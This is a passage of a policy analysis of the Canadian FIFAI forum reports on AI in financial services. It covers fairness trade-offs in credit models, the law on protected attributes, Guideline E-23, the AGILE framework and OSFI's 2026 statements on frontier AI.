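The groups' approval rates differ by 18 percentage points, although the model has no information about group membership. If the bank does not record group membership either, it knows only that it approved 70 of 100 people in one district and 40 of 100 in the other. It cannot calculate the gap between the groups and may not suspect that there is one.

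A bank that knows about the gap could close it by setting a lower threshold for group B. Approving 80% of group B in district 1 and 60% in district 2 would bring the total to 64. But two applicants who were identical except for their group would then have different chances of approval. OSFI and GRI describe this as a conflict between group fairness (parity between groups) and individual fairness (parity between similar individuals), and note that it is generally impossible to optimise both.

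The bank could instead stop using the district and approve 55% of all applicants, which would produce the same number of loans and, on average, no gap. But if the district helps predict repayment, the bank would make more mistakes. The report leaves this trade-off to each institution's "ethical values".

It is also debatable whether the original gap is unfair. If exactly 70% of applicants in district 1 and 40% in district 2 would repay, whatever their group, and the model identifies them perfectly, then every creditworthy applicant in both groups gets a loan. The model passes a test of equal treatment for creditworthy applicants but fails a test of equal approval rates. To pass both, the bank would have to change who is able to repay, which no threshold can do.

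### Should banks collect protected attributes?

To run either test, a bank needs to know which groups its applicants belong to. Participants agreed that the culture had to change so that people would see collecting this information as a way to help evaluate models, not as a disadvantage to customers. But customers have reasons to be wary, since a bank could leak their data or use it against them. CDT (2024), a US digital rights organisation, lists safeguards that include letting people choose whether to share the data, having a separate team oversee compliance, and doing privacy impact assessments. The report has no comparable list and calls the matter "an area for further exploration".

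The law also differs between countries. An endnote in the report compares four jurisdictions:

| Jurisdiction | Rules according to the endnote |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Firms may collect gender data and use it in AI models |
| European Union | Firms may collect gender data but not use it as a feature in models for individual lending decisions |
| United States | Firms may neither collect nor use gender data |
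| Canada | No explicit ban on collecting and using protected attributes to assess bias |

The endnote's US entry is too sweeping, because it is roughly right about credit cards but wrong about mortgages. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) lists exceptions in *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, including one for lenders that test their own compliance. For loans to buy or refinance a main home, lenders must ask for ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age, according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*. If applicants decline to answer, the lender notes their ethnicity, race and sex as far as it can from their appearance or surname.

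US law on unequal outcomes has changed since the report. In April 2026, the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated in *12 CFR Part 1002* that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. Under that form of liability, a lending policy with discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification could be illegal even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The change took effect on July 21, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Two organisations sued to challenge it in October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. US mortgage lenders still collect data that can reveal unequal outcomes, but Regulation B no longer makes them liable for those outcomes alone.

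In the report, OSFI and GRI also mistakenly cite the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms for the rules against discrimination. The Charter binds governments, but a private bank is subject mainly to the Canadian Human Rights Act, which lists more protected characteristics, including marital status.

### What happens when a lender ignores gender

Stephanie Kelley of Western University, who spoke at the forum, had already studied how such laws affect borrowers. In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) trained statistical and machine-learning models on a large public dataset of non-mortgage loans from Home Credit, a global fintech lender. They simulated three legal regimes, in which lenders could collect and use gender data, collect it but not use it, or do neither.

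In INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, co-author Anton Ovchinnikov reports that removing gender data increased discrimination by nearly 2.8 times and reduced profit by about 0.25%. The study measured discrimination by comparing men's and women's positive predictive values, the share of approved applicants who repay. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender probably held women to a stricter standard.

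Ovchinnikov explains this with a simplified example in which women are better borrowers than men with the same work experience, so a woman with three years' experience may be as safe as a man with five. But because most past borrowers are men, a model without gender data learns mainly from men and refuses everyone with three years' experience, including women who would have repaid.

Kelley and colleagues also tested four remedies. Lenders could remove some men from the training data, add more women, or use gender only when choosing the model's settings. All three reduced discrimination, but they also reduced accuracy and profit by varying amounts. The fourth was to predict each applicant's gender from other data and use the prediction in the lending decision. The predictions were up to 91% accurate, and this method cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%, according to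 INSEAD Knowledge. The accuracy of the predictions also shows that much of the information about gender remains in the data after a bank deletes the gender column. A regulator might well object to this method where the law forbids using gender. OSFI and GRI list the same four techniques in an endnote but don't cite the study or its results.

The study is good evidence that unawareness can backfire, but it used one lender's data and one attribute. Gender data helped women because they were better borrowers than men. For a group that defaulted more often than average, the same data could lead a model to approve fewer people. The case for collecting protected attributes to measure discrimination is therefore stronger than the case for using them in decisions. Kelley and colleagues similarly say that firms should "at minimum" be able to measure discrimination, and ideally take steps to reduce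 it.

### Why the report sets no fairness metric

OSFI and GRI explain the fairness problem well but do not choose a metric or say how large a gap is acceptable. They write that institutions would need to define what is fair for each use of AI.

This restraint is reasonable, partly because a measure that suits lending may not suit hiring. Insurance models are meant to treat people unequally in some ways, and OSFI's *How ethical subjectivity complicates AI regulation* gives the example of charging more to drivers who keep crashing. A single limit could also push a bank to lend to people who cannot repay, which would hurt both them and the bank. OSFI does not handle consumer matters, so it would have been an odd body to decide what Canadians owe each other.

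But the report could have recommended more to institutions without choosing a number for them. It recommends documenting the rationale for ethical decisions, and could have added that a bank should choose its fairness measure before seeing the results and explain the choice. Otherwise, the bank in the example above could report that it treats all creditworthy applicants equally and omit the 18-point gap.

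## How was the report received, and what became of its ideas?

Much of the published commentary on the report came from law firms, and most of it was summary. *AI in Financial Services*, published in 2023 by the Canadian firm McMillan, goes through the four EDGE headings and describes the report as a "prelude" to enhanced OSFI guidance. This was a practical reading, because the report was not binding but banks would have to follow the new version of Guideline E-23 that OSFI had promised. OSFI encouraged this reading. According to the Global Risk Institute, Mizdrak said at its June 2023 event that the goal was to develop more AI guidance in the near future.

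McMillan's version drops some of the report's hedging, calling the characteristics of good governance "essential" where FIFAI participants had called them "desirable". It also lists only four of the five characteristics. The report's executive summary leaves out the same one, so the lawyers may have relied on that summary.

The trade press mostly repeated the official account. Insurance Portal's *Implications of artificial intelligence studied in superintendent’s report* quotes the news release at length and adds the report's observation that explainability and ethics are newer concerns than data and governance. The four questions about explainability reached supervisors abroad through the Financial Stability Institute paper that cites them.

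Criticism from consumer or privacy groups is hard to find, perhaps because the report imposed no rules. One of the clearer criticisms came from OSFI. When it announced plans for a second forum, it acknowledged that the 2023 report may not have sufficiently addressed some challenges, according to Mondaq's *AI use by financial institutions*.

### From "ideas" to "pillars"

Descriptions of EDGE became grander over time. In the 2023 executive summary, OSFI and GRI wrote only that they had grouped the workshops' "ideas" under four headings. OSFI's news release, *Artificial Intelligence in Finance requires specific safeguards*, presented EDGE as meeting a need for "guiding principles". A later OSFI article, *How financial regulators can keep pace with AI innovation*, described the principles as "guiding the use and regulation of AI", though it repeated the disclaimer that they are not guidance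 from any regulator.

By 2025, a law firm's headline was calling the EDGE principles "OSFI's principles", although the text of Mondaq's *Balancing innovation and risk* describes them more carefully as the forum's "proposed framework". An article on the Global Risk Institute's website, *Trust in AI is possible but certain principles need to be followed*, calls the EDGE approach "universal in its application". In the final report of the second forum, FIFAI II, OSFI and its partners write that the first forum established EDGE as "pillars for responsible AI adoption".

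They also describe what "adherence" to EDGE involves, including "appropriate explainability and disclosure" and "strong, risk-based governance". These phrases are about as vague as the original headings, but the new wording could still mislead people. For example, a compliance officer who reads only the 2025 headline might spend months documenting "EDGE compliance" that no supervisor had asked for.

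### What participants wanted from regulators

The report's chapter on regulation describes the kind of rules that participants did want:

- Rules should be based on principles, so that they last as technology changes. They should be clear about what is allowed without being so prescriptive that they stifle innovation.
- Federal and provincial regulators should be consistent with each other.
- Requirements should be proportionate to an institution's size and capabilities and to the materiality of the use.
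- There should be standards for managing suppliers or reviewing them independently, and no regulatory advantage in buying a model instead of building one, or the reverse.
- Regulators could create sandboxes, in which institutions test new ideas with the regulator's involvement.
- Institutions need more guidance on best practices, but as industry recommendations and not as regulatory expectations.

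The last request follows from the first, because principles leave room for interpretation and institutions want help interpreting them. But a best practice with no regulatory force cannot give a bank much certainty, because the bank could follow it carefully and still not satisfy its supervisor.

Participants got some of what they wanted in the new version of OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, which is principles-based and applies in proportion to an institution's size, complexity and risk. Quebec's financial regulator issued its own model risk guideline in June 2025, which Mondaq describes as largely aligned with E-23, though OSFI's is more explicit about AI. Insurers subject to both have to compare them and follow the stricter requirement.

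However, supplier standards, sandboxes and harmonised rules appear again as recommendations in the FIFAI II report. In it, OSFI and its partners note that financial regulation in Canada spans 14 jurisdictions and that uncertainty about the rules may make institutions hesitate to invest in AI.

Participants also wanted regulators' rules to fit with Bill C-27, a federal bill on privacy and AI that the report describes as forthcoming. The bill included the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. OSFI and GRI had cited the act as a further reason to consider customer impact when rating a model's risk. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued on January 6, 2025, but OSFI still included customer impact among the rating factors in E-23.

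### The new Guideline E-23

OSFI published a draft of Guideline E-23 on November 20, 2023, seven months after the FIFAI report, and took comments until March 22, 2024. According to Blakes' *OSFI releases final Guideline E-23 for model risk management*, the final version came out on September 11, 2025, and takes effect on May 1, 2027. OSFI had proposed a twelve-month transition, but respondents asked for three years.

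The guideline now covers all federally regulated financial institutions, not just deposit-takers. McMillan had expected it to cover pension plans too, but OSFI dropped them. In *Guideline E-23*, the letter OSFI published with the final text, Munipalle says this was because OSFI has a different mandate for pension plans and other industry guidance is available.

The guideline and the FIFAI report have a good deal in common:

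| Theme | FIFAI report | Guideline E-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Depends on what needs explaining, who needs it, how material the use is and how complex the model is | Requirements "may vary based on the model's purpose, level of autonomy, regulatory requirements" or effects on customers and others |
| Data | Accurate, reliable, complete, representative, consistent and compliant | "Accurate and fit-for-use", "relevant and representative", "compliant", "traceable" and "timely" |
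| Governance | A broad team that could include legal and ethics functions | A multi-disciplinary team, "including legal or ethics professionals as appropriate" |
| Ethics | Fairness, privacy, consent, recourse and new ethics roles | Owners of AI models consider potential "biased outcomes, negative social and ethical implications, or privacy risks" |

E-23 differs from the FIFAI report mainly in that it assigns tasks. For explainability, the model's owner considers how much is required before anyone builds the model. A reviewer independent of the developers later confirms that the outputs are explainable enough for the intended use. A supervisor can ask to see the records of both steps, so these tasks are much easier to check than anything in the FIFAI report.

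According to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, Guideline E-23 prohibits no modelling approach. Under E-23, owners of "black box" models should consider alternative controls. This is close to the view of the many FIFAI participants who would accept an opaque model within set limits. The guideline is less clear about what a refused borrower can expect. Institutions should communicate explanations to "the appropriate stakeholders", but the guideline defines a "model stakeholder" as someone involved in the model's lifecycle, use or governance. Its examples include developers, reviewers and lawyers, but not customers.

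The most useful addition on data is traceability. An institution should document where its data came from, and its inventory should list each model's version and data sources. This would help a bank that has retrained a model several times and can't reproduce an old decision. Respondents objected that tracing data across many systems would be hard. OSFI kept the requirement but said the effort should depend on the model's risk rating.

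The two documents are most alike on governance, though E-23 adds a role missing from the report's diagram of ten functions, a "model approver" with authority to decide. Participants had disagreed about whether validators should join a project early, and OSFI allows some flexibility. It wants compliance, ethics, legal and risk staff involved early and the review kept independent of development, but a reviewer's duties may include advising developers on whether a model suits its purpose.

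Soundness, which had no heading in the FIFAI report, is prominent again. Reviewers assess a model's "conceptual soundness and performance", and institutions set thresholds for how far performance may fall.

Ethics gets the least attention in OSFI's Guideline E-23. Its main text has no fairness measure and nothing on customer consent, recourse or the collection of protected attributes. OSFI expects biases in institutions' data to be "understood and managed", which is difficult when a bank does not record which customers belong to the groups that might be affected. The guideline also links unfair outputs to reputational risk, much as the forum did.

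### No relief on suppliers' models

Respondents to the draft asked for more guidance on explainability, and Munipalle replied that OSFI had added it throughout the model lifecycle. Some respondents wanted lighter development requirements for models from outside suppliers, balanced by stricter reviews. Others asked what to do when a supplier refuses to provide enough documentation. OSFI made no exception in either case and left each institution responsible for getting the documents it needs.

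Respondents also wanted a grace period to validate a supplier's update after deploying it. OSFI refused, but it will let institutions have an exceptions policy for limited uses of a model before validation is complete.

OSFI takes a strict approach to a problem that FIFAI participants had hoped to share with others through certification, common standards or disclosure to the regulator. Its position is logical, since a bank that cannot check a model should not rely on it for important decisions. But a large bank can threaten to take its business elsewhere, while a small one may have to accept whatever documents the supplier offers. Strict rules may therefore push smaller institutions towards simpler models or fewer suppliers.

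### Did the forum influence the guideline?

Neither the main text of E-23 nor the letter published with it mentions FIFAI or EDGE. The similarities are weak evidence of influence because OSFI was already planning the revision in 2022, before the FIFAI report came out, with explainability as one of its three headings. According to Mondaq's *OSFI announces proposed revisions to Guideline E-23 on model risk management*, the plan also included a risk-based approach, in which compliance would depend on a model's materiality, complexity and use, and better controls on data lineage, the record of where data came from and how it changed.

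The forum may have had more influence on the inclusion of ethics professionals and customer impact, but these could also have come from the consultation or other regulators' work. Ten people from OSFI attended the workshops, and they probably learned something they later used.

### FIFAI II and the AGILE framework

More than 170 people took part in the second forum, compared with the 57 named in the first report. GRI held four workshops between May and November 2025 with varying combinations of OSFI, the Bank of Canada, the Department of Finance, the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada and FINTRAC, the agency that tracks money laundering. The final report, published on March 23, 2026, has a similar disclaimer.

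In it, OSFI and its partners call EDGE "the foundation for responsible adoption" but write that AI risks have grown beyond its scope. Mondaq's *OSFI pivots to AGILE framework for effective management of AI risks* takes this to mean that EDGE is necessary but no longer sufficient. That seems right, because the first forum dealt mainly with an institution's own use of AI. A bank that can explain every loan decision could still lose money to a fraudster who clones a customer's voice.

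The new framework, AGILE, has five parts:

- Awareness means keeping up with AI risks, for example by running stress tests in which AI causes widespread job losses and more borrowers default.
- Guardrails are controls such as human oversight of high-impact decisions and regular checks on suppliers.
- Innovation means investing in AI, including for fraud detection and cyber defence.
- Learning covers training for staff, managers and boards, and education for customers.
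- Ecosystem Resiliency covers protection of the whole financial system, such as faster sharing of information about threats.

Most of EDGE's topics now come under Guardrails, where the advice is more specific than in 2023. Customers should be able to choose between a short explanation and a detailed one, and to opt out of AI where possible without losing access to a product. They should also have "clear avenues for timely redress". But institutions only need to explain important decisions "to the extent technically feasible", so a bank could choose an opaque model and then use its opacity as a reason for explaining less.

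FIFAI II also supports AI adoption more strongly. OSFI and its partners treat inaction as the biggest danger AI poses, a view they credit to the workshops. This is hard to reconcile with some of the dangers they describe, such as AI agents that move corporate deposits so quickly that they destabilise a bank. Slow adoption may well be the greatest risk to a firm's competitive position, but that doesn't make it the greatest risk to depositors.

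### Have institutions followed EDGE?

According to the FIFAI II report, participants thought that Canadian institutions had "generally aligned" with EDGE. Many of the participants worked for those institutions. The report's supporting evidence is a 2025 ranking by Evident Insights, a firm that benchmarks AI use in banking and insurance. Canada's five biggest banks and two of its insurers made the global top 15 for "transparency of responsible AI activities".

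That is a good result, but a bank can be transparent about responsible AI without adhering to EDGE. It could publish detailed policies on fairness and still have a large, unexplained gap between the approval rates of two groups. The ranking also includes only seven Canadian institutions, all of which probably have more money and staff for AI than a small trust company. Testing a sample of models and explanations at institutions of different sizes would provide better evidence.

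### Generative AI and OSFI's statements in 2026

The 2023 report does not discuss generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or agentic AI, which can act by itself. It mentions chatbots only as needing less explanation than credit or capital models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, probably too late for most of the workshops, but the report could still have covered it because it was published the following April.

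The remark about chatbots made sense when they mainly answered routine questions, but it doesn't suit an assistant that advises people on their debts or an agent that can move their money. The report's more general point, that the need for explanation depends on the use, holds up better. Respondents to the E-23 draft asked whether low-risk uses of ChatGPT, such as summarising documents, could be exempt from the requirements for high-risk models. Munipalle gave no blanket exemption and left institutions to rate each use in context.

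EDGE is less helpful on how attackers might use a powerful model, which was a major concern for OSFI in 2026. In April, OSFI emailed banks' technology chiefs to warn them about Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*). A Canadian financial sector group discussed such models that month, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector*. OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a bulletin on the most advanced models, advises institutions to maintain strong basic security, manage suppliers more closely and prepare to keep operating during disruption.

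On October 8, OSFI (2026) released a risk update on frontier AI. In it, OSFI warned that these models can amplify cyber, technology, third-party and reputational risks, and that institutions need stronger governance, controls and testing, according to The Canadian Press' *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (2026).

The day before the update, Peter Routledge, the head of OSFI, said at a GRI summit that the regulator was considering an AI "safety code" with minimum standards for banks. Chouiekh (2026) reports in *Canada’s banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks* that OSFI had not yet drafted the code and that consultation could begin as early as spring. Routledge said the code would probably build on FIFAI and on OSFI's work with the Financial Stability Board, an international body. Such a code would link the forum to OSFI's formal expectations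 much more clearly than anything in E-23 does. But its purpose would be to stop weaknesses at one institution from spreading to others, so it might draw more on FIFAI II than on EDGE.

It is uncertain how strict such a code would be. On November 2, Routledge said that too much emphasis on stability can stifle innovation (McIntyre, 2026, *Peter Routledge thinks Canada’s financial system can handle more failure*). OSFI was reconsidering whether years of added safeguards had held back innovation and competition in banking. These remarks were not specifically about AI, but they suggest OSFI may be reluctant to add many new requirements.
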